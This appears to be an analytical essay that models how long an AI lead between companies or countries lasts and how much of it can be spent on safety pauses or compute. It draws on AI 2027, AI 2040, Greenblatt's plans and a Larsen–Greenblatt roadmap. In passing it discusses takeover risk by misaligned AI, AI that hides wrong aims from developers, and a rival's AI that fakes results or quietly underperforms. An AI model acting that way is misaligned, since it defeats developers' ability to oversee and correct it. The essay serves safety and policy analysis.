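The reinvestment range suits countries better than companies. At n = 0.1, a tenfold income lead widens the hardware ratio by about 26 per cent a year before any catch-up, and at n = 0.003 by less than 1 per cent. Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 equalled 55 per cent of its revenue, and outside investors can supply far more. For companies, the feedback from revenue to hardware could therefore be much faster than Sytsma allows. It could also break down more easily, because a follower can spend investors' money instead of earning its own first.

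### What a follower can still do

Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader first became five times as rich, and let the follower intervene. He tested two packages of measures at three strengths.

Full-stack denial holds back both the leader's research and its hardware, for example by cutting off advanced chips and data-centre construction supplies. At medium strength it reduces u and n by a fifth, raises q by 0.04 and h by 0.02, and increases the effect of hardware shortages. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. It reduces v by a fifth and u by a tenth, and raises w by 0.02. The table gives the share of runs in which the follower avoided a hundredfold gap within the twenty years.

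| Measures | Technology | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Self-reinforcing | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial | Not self-reinforcing | 30% | 67% | 93% |
| Containment | Self-reinforcing | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment | Not self-reinforcing | 10% | 14% | 19% |

Where strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by 1.3 years on average with self-reinforcing technology and by 6.9 years without it.

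Denial works well without self-reinforcement because it weakens several links of the loop at once. With self-reinforcement it usually fails, largely because of the numbers Sytsma chose. Strong denial lowers self-feedback by 0.06, but the positive values drawn for self-feedback range up to 0.50. Only 12 per cent of them are small enough for strong denial to turn negative, which is close to the share of runs in which it succeeded. A measure that reduced self-feedback by 0.3 would presumably do far better, but it is unknown whether any real policy could do that, and the simulations don't address the question. The results without self-reinforcement rest on only about 80 runs.

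Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this when technology is self-reinforcing: strong denial avoids a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower acts early, and that share falls quickly the longer the follower waits. The conclusion is less convincing for the other runs, where strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points and, at a fivefold gap, succeeds three times as often as weak denial. A follower there might do better to take the time to prepare strong denial than to start weak denial sooner.

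A lead that depends on reinvestment is the easiest kind to interrupt, and the follower that cuts off a careful leader's supplies may be the reckless rival.

### Adding a reckless follower

Sytsma measures income, which isn't the same as the ability to defend anyone. He also assumes that both sides' AI systems do what their operators want and that AI can fully replace human labour. When he relaxes the assumption about labour, a decisive advantage remains possible, but a lead in deployment may take longer to turn into a lead in income.

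*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a separate RAND paper co-written by Sytsma, models how shared danger affects the choice between restraint and racing, whereas the economic model covers compounding leads. Two states decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries and then, in each period, whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that expects to suffer from any catastrophe it causes has some reason not to cheat. But that fear doesn't deter a state that cheats purely to get ahead, so the other side has to be able to detect cheating.

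One can put recklessness into the economic model by giving the follower extra growth from its own research. With a and b as the leader's and the rival's growth rates,

change in technology gap = u · (deployment gap) − q · (technology gap) − (b − a)

In the running example, b − a is 0.693. We assume that this is the rival's extra growth in technology, that the leader starts ten times ahead in both technology and deployment, and that hardware stays plentiful.

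With the scaling-wall values, the rival catches up with the leader's technology after 2.7 years. It then overtakes the leader and ends up about 20 times ahead, whereas in Sytsma's version the two sides would drift towards parity.

Self-reinforcing technology doesn't guarantee that a lead will grow when the rival is reckless and grows faster. In Sytsma's model, even the smallest lead widens because nothing steadily counteracts it. Here the rival's extra growth does, so the lead keeps widening only if it is large enough for the feedback to outweigh that growth. With the intelligence-explosion values, the leader has to be 32 times ahead in both technology and deployment. At ten times ahead, it stays in front for 6.6 years, twice as long as under plain exponential growth, and then the same feedback helps the rival. If self-feedback were 0.50 instead of 0.1, the leader would need to be only 3.2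 times ahead, and a tenfold lead would keep widening.

Caution can also weaken the loop. A leader that withholds a model until its safeguards are ready forgoes the revenue and experience the model would have brought in. In the extreme case, a leader that keeps all its models in-house has no lead in deployment. With the intelligence-explosion values, it would have to be about 1,000 times ahead in technology, instead of 32, to keep its lead from shrinking.

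## How much caution a lead can pay for

A leader that holds back for safety is spending part of its lead. Under exponential growth, one substitution gives the amount it can afford. Let s be the fraction by which the leader grows more slowly than the rival, so that a = (1 − s) · b. The catch-up time, ln K / (b − a), then becomes ln K / (s · b). Since ln K / b is the time lag T, the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level,

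t* = T / s

A leader that is six months ahead (T = 0.5) and grows 20 per cent more slowly than its rival (s = 0.2) keeps its lead for T / s = 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 years. If it stops growing altogether, s is 1 and the lead lasts six months. In the running example, T is 1.1 years and s is one-third, so the lead lasts 3.3 years.

| Time lag | 10% slower | 20% slower | 50% slower | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
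| 2 months | 20 months | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 20 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 6.7 years | 3.3 years | 16 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 20 years | 10 years | 4 years | 2 years |

Slowing down by 20 per cent for a year uses up 2.4 months of the leader's lead, and pausing for a month uses up one month. A six-month lead would allow a two-month pause followed by 20 months of working 20 per cent slower.

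Stopping all development for two weeks uses up only about a tenth of a lead of four or five months, which is roughly how far the best Chinese models trail on general benchmarks. But doing so every two months amounts to growing 23 per cent more slowly, and would use up a five-month lead in under two years. Stopping one kind of training while other research continues uses up less of the lead. Delaying a release uses up none of it if development continues internally, though it does cost revenue.

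A leader that needs superiority can't use up its whole lead. If the rival grows 4-fold a year, staying 1.5 times ahead takes a lead of three and a half months. A leader that starts six months ahead can therefore lose two and a half months, which lets it progress 20 per cent more slowly for about a year. The relevant lead is the one over the nearest rival, which may be another American company rather than a Chinese one.

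A leader may be able to take some caution without losing ground, because s depends on its speed relative to the rival's, not relative to its own top speed. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagine a leading company, OpenBrain, whose AI makes its algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. They estimate that algorithms account for about half of all progress, so OpenBrain would advance 25 per cent faster overall. If its rival were still moving at the old pace, OpenBrain could slow down by a fifth and keep its lead. The advantage is fragile, though, because in the same scenario China could speed up its own research by nearly 50 per cent by stealing the model.

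### When the rival follows the leader

The T/s rule assumes that the rival keeps its pace whatever the leader does, but a rival that relies on the leader's discoveries slows down when the leader does. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too.

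Suppose a copier whose own research would give it 2-fold growth a year has settled six months behind a leader growing 4-fold a year. If the leader slows by 20 per cent, the T/s rule predicts that the copier will catch up after 2.5 years. In the copying model, the lag instead shrinks to four and a half months and stays there, so the copier never catches up. Its growth falls with the leader's, from 4-fold a year to 3-fold. If the leader stops completely, the copier catches up in a little over eight months, rather than the six predicted by the T/s rule.

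Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt consider a case like this in a very rough draft of a safety roadmap, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They write that if leaked models and algorithms drive most Chinese progress, slowing down early gives up almost nothing. American companies could then choose to advance only as fast as China would on its own, which they call "China match".

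Anthropic would rather stop the evasion of chip controls and the copying of American models' outputs. It argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by doing so. By the T/s rule, a lead of that size would last five to ten years if the leader went 20 per cent slower. In the copying model, halving the copying rate doubles the time the leader can stop completely, from about eight months to almost seventeen. The two approaches can work together, because a leader that expects to tighten its security has a reason to go slowly until it has done so.

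### Giving research compute to safety

A leader with 5 times the rival's research compute can devote 80 per cent of its own compute to safety and still have as much left for capability research as the rival has in total. Whether the leader also improves as fast as the rival depends on the leader's software and on how reckless the rival is. Under the software law, growth rises with research compute to the power λ. The table uses the earlier illustrative values, in which the leader also has twice the rival's software level, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5.

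| Research compute given to safety | Leader's software growth rate divided by an equally careful rival's | The same, if the rival's m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 65% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.07 | 0.7 |

The leader's software lead over the reckless rival keeps growing as long as the leader diverts less than about 65 per cent. If it diverts more, the rival starts to close the gap.

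Because λ is below 1, software progress slows by a smaller proportion than the share of research compute the leader diverts. Diverting a fifth slows it by 13 per cent, and diverting half slows it by 34 per cent. If the leader's growth comes equally from software and new chips, and it still trains its models on as many chips as before, diverting half slows its total growth by only 17 per cent. A six-month lead over an otherwise equally fast rival would then last 2.9 years. If λ were 1, so that software progress slowed in proportion to the compute diverted, the lead would last two years.

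This yields much more safety than a pause for the same loss of lead, provided that the safety researchers can use the compute. But a pause, unlike compute, gives people time to understand what they have built before the next model arrives.

### The longest affordable pause

When growth accelerates strongly enough, a leader pulls away from even a reckless rival and can stop for a while and still stay ahead. Suppose ε is 0.3, the leader is 10 times ahead, and m is 1.5. If the growth law held forever, the leader would reach infinite effective compute after 1 / (0.3 × 1.386) = 2.40 years. The rival's growth rate today is 1.5 × 1.386 / 10^0.3 = 1.04, so the rival would get there after 1 / (0.3 × 1.04) = 3.20 years.

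As before, the side with the earlier date pulls away. A pause postpones the leader's date by exactly the length of the pause and leaves the rival's where it was. The longest affordable pause is therefore the difference between them, 0.79 years or nine and a half months. In general it is

(K^ε − m) / (ε · m · g)

where g is the leader's growth rate today. With m at 1, this is simply the time lag, as it is under exponential growth.

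Measuring the lead as a ratio gives the same answer. The leader grows faster than the rival only while it is more than 1.5^(1/0.3) = 3.9 times ahead. During the pause, the rival grows 2.6-fold in nine and a half months, which reduces the ratio from 10 to 3.9.

| Length of pause | Ratio when the leader restarts | Rival's growth rate divided by the leader's | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.6 | 0.82 | back to 10 within nine months |
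| 6 months | 5.7 | 0.89 | leader pulls away |
| 9 months | 4.1 | 0.98 | leader pulls away, slowly at first |
| 12 months | 2.9 | 1.09 | rival catches up in 21 months |
| 18 months | 1.2 | 1.42 | rival catches up in 3 months |

The rival speeds up as it grows, so each month of the pause lowers the ratio by a larger factor than the month before. The ratio falls by a factor of 1.76 in the first six months and 1.98 in the next six.

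Pauses also add up. The leader can stop for three months three times, but a fourth pause takes the total past nine and a half months and lets the rival win.

Once the rival is growing faster than the leader, every pause permanently shortens the lead. If the leader is only 3 times ahead, the rival will catch up in 1.9 years without a pause and in 1.4 years with a three-month pause, a loss of six months. Each month of pause brings parity forward by 1 / (m − 1) months, where m is the rival's growth rate divided by the leader's. That is two months here and would be ten if m were 1.1. The loss is larger against a less reckless rival because that rival would take much longer to catch up. A leader 10 times ahead loses nothing lasting from the same three-month pause.

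A leader could not rely on the nine and a half months in practice. If ε is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the allowable pause falls to ten weeks, and below 0.18 it falls to zero. A lead of 1.7 times, which is closer to the measured leads, would allow a five-month pause at ε = 0.3 if the rival were equally careful, less than two months if the rival's coefficient were 10 per cent higher, and none if it were 18 per cent higher. The leader can only watch the two growth rates and restart before the rival's exceeds the rate at which the leader expects to grow after restarting.

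### Plans that spend a lead

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political will they need and how much time they provide for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and provides ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, the company's leaders care little about the risk, and a small team does what it can with limited compute. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under a Plan E with almost no safety effort.

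The measured lags of four to eight months fit Plan C. They are too short for Plan B, which needs a three-year lead. At 4-fold annual growth, that lead is a ratio of 64, while today's ratio is around 2, so the government would have to create most of the lead by holding others back. Plan A's ten years would require a ratio of about a million, so that time can come only from everyone slowing down.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario with a lead the size of Plan C's. Most of OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, and the leading Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. The race continues in one ending, and the leader slows down in the other, more hopeful one. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi describes the slowdown as a hard reset at a crucial moment, closer to a desperate last attempt than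 to a strategy, and says it was written to succeed in order to show that success is possible. A six-month lead would allow a reset of at most six months, and none if the rival had just stolen the leader's best model.

In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a recommendation called *AI 2040*, which describes how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but believe they can slow it until the world is ready. The recommended course is again called Plan A, and the alternatives include Plan C, titled "Burn the Lead".

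*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) retells Plan C, in which the president seeks a deal with China, but China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading American laboratory, about to fully automate its research, reluctantly pauses. Its competitors catch up and China narrows the gap. The companies then tell the president that they can give 20 per cent of their compute to safety and "still move comfortably faster than China", and AI resumes building better AI.

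The companies' claim is believable. With λ at 0.6, a company with no software lead over a rival whose m is 1.5 could give up 20 per cent of its research compute and still keep pace, if it had 2.5 times as much as the rival to begin with. Taking the 20 per cent out of training runs too would add a one-time lag of two months. The claim doesn't establish whether a fifth of the compute is enough to make the result safe.

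*AI 2040* calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", arguing that a few months are too little for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argues that a capable AI with the wrong aims may hide them, so developers can't count on finding and fixing each fault as it appears. He thinks they will probably have to stop several times before reaching superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. He expects the delays to add up to more than a year, and isn't sure that a decade would be enough.

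Four restarts of three months each would take a year, which is longer than any follower's measured lag. If Kokotajlo is right about the time needed, a lead like today's is too short for the safety work, however willing the company is to do it. If alignment takes a few months, as others expect, the lead is just about long enough. Both views rest on the same arithmetic but differ on how hard alignment is.

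Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. "Takeoff" here means the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that could take over. The last column is each plan's takeoff time minus Plan D's, which is the lead needed to take that long alone while a rival went through takeoff at Plan D's speed.

| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Lag needed to do it alone |
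|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 5 years |
| B: sabotage of China | 2–3 years | 50% | 1–2 years |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 6 months |
| C: burn the lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 5 weeks |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | none |

Lifland has very little confidence in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than the race, yet cuts the risk of takeover from 75 to 60 per cent. Five extra weeks could hardly account for that reduction, so most of it presumably comes from how hard the company works on safety throughout. That is encouraging for a leader with a small lead, since such effort requires compute and attention more than time.

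Larsen and Greenblatt's roadmap assumes a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. It suggests that the company keep advancing its AI until the AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and the related safety work. The company would then pause, and hand over that work only when it has good reason to trust the AI. Pausing later allows the AI to do more safety research in each month of the pause.

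The pause arithmetic supports this advice, because the leader can pause for the same number of months early or late. But waiting means running more capable models before anyone knows they are safe, and Larsen and Greenblatt would pause sooner if the methods for controlling such models were failing. They would also save some of the lead, because the AI that takes over the research will need to proceed carefully too, while competing against less careful rivals. A company that used five months of a six-month lead on the pause could then go 10 per cent slower than its rivals for ten months.

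Even so, they consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of the plan. They also discuss a more drastic option, in which the leader stops for good, lets others overtake it, puts everything into safety and gives the results away. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to this, and they are unsure whether the new leaders would use the results. They add that the second doubt is convenient for a company that wants to stay in the lead.

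### Safety work that speeds up the leader

Some safety work may make up for the time it takes, a benefit not counted above, because a developer can use AI researchers only as far as it can trust them. According to the roadmap, people's ability to follow the work would become the bottleneck once AI is capable enough. A smarter model would then get no more done, because the developer would have to hold it back until someone had checked its results. A method that made the model trustworthy would remove the bottleneck and raise the leader's growth rate.

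If the leader gives a share d of its research compute to safety, it loses no speed as long as each remaining unit of compute does 1 / (1 − d) times as much useful research as before. Diverting 20 per cent means the rest must become 25 per cent more productive, and diverting 50 per cent means it must become twice as productive. A 25 per cent gain sounds achievable if researchers currently spend much of their time on checking, but doubling productivity would take a breakthrough.

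A rival that skips the checks may also be growing more slowly than it appears. If its AI fakes results or quietly does poor work, some of its apparent progress isn't real, and m is lower than it seems. But the rival might not find out until much later, and it could still build something dangerous before then.

Kokotajlo doesn't expect safety measures to fully make up for the speed they take away. He compares them to seat belts and airbags, which make a car safer but always add to its price, and thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed. The argument that safety measures can make up for lost speed is stronger for the next few models than for the last step to superintelligence. Rivals will also want to copy any safety method that raises productivity. This would take away the leader's gain in speed, but it would also make the rivals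 safer, which is one of the roadmap's hoped-for endings.

### Slowing both sides

An agreement between the two sides affects how long the lead lasts more than any of these measures. A leader that slows down alone uses up its lag, but if both sides halve their growth rates, the lag lengthens and the lead lasts twice as long. If the agreement holds both sides to the same pace, s is zero and the leader can be as careful as it likes for as long as the agreement lasts.

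In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make such a deal in 2029. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops for the first year, though existing models keep running. Development then resumes slowly and in the open, stops again in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and continues towards superintelligence in 2040.

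Secret projects are the obvious weakness. In the scenario, each side is confident after a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. Suppose an open project uses 30 per cent of the world's compute and a secret one uses 1 per cent, with equally good software, m = 1.5 and λ = 0.6. The secret project would need about five years to make the software progress that the open one could make in one year at full speed. This supports Kokotajlo's view that smuggled chips wouldn't be enough to keep up.

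The comparison becomes less reassuring as the stock of chips grows. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal halts software progress from about 2030 but lets total compute rise roughly 100-fold by 2033, and 100-fold again by 2040. If a secret project still had 1 per cent of the world's compute in 2033, it would have as much as the whole world had in 2030. If the deal collapsed, everyone would race with far more chips than before. A 100-fold increase in research compute makes software progress 16 times as fast at λ = 0.6, so a rival could make up six months of progress at the old rate in under two weeks.

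The AI Futures Project proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could seize or disable them (China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia), or give the rival a switch to shut them off. If the deal broke down, both would fall back to roughly the compute they had at the start. This works only if both sides would destroy that much valuable equipment in a crisis. One critic quoted by thezvi also can't imagine Canadian voters accepting the data centres.

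The leader would also have to give up much of its lead, because Plan A requires developers to publish nearly all their research and aims for companies in many countries to catch up. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by someone who works on verification at METR, accepts that this would wipe out valuable trade secrets and a huge part of the United States' lead over China. A leader that relies on its own caution needs its lead as protection. Plan A relies on verification instead, and if that fails after the research is public, the leader has no lead left to fall back on.

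Barak's argument for safety relied on defenders having more compute than attackers, but he still praised the plan's openness and wide distribution of AI. Other objections thezvi collects are that neither government would ever agree, and that superintelligence isn't coming soon enough to make the plan worthwhile. According to Hamamoto, five of the plan's authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 3 to 15 per cent, and the chance of the race at 25 to 50 per cent.

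Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One measure on his list would limit developers to using 20 per cent of their compute for research and development, with the rest serving customers. This would protect a careful American company from its American competitors, since they would all slow down together, but it could greatly reduce the company's lead over a foreign rival. A developer that now used half its compute for research and development would have to cut that share by a factor of 2.5. At 4-fold annual growth, this would set the developer back eight months, whether the cut came at once or gradually. That would use up a typical lead unless China accepted the invitation or depended on American progress as heavily as Kokotajlo believes.
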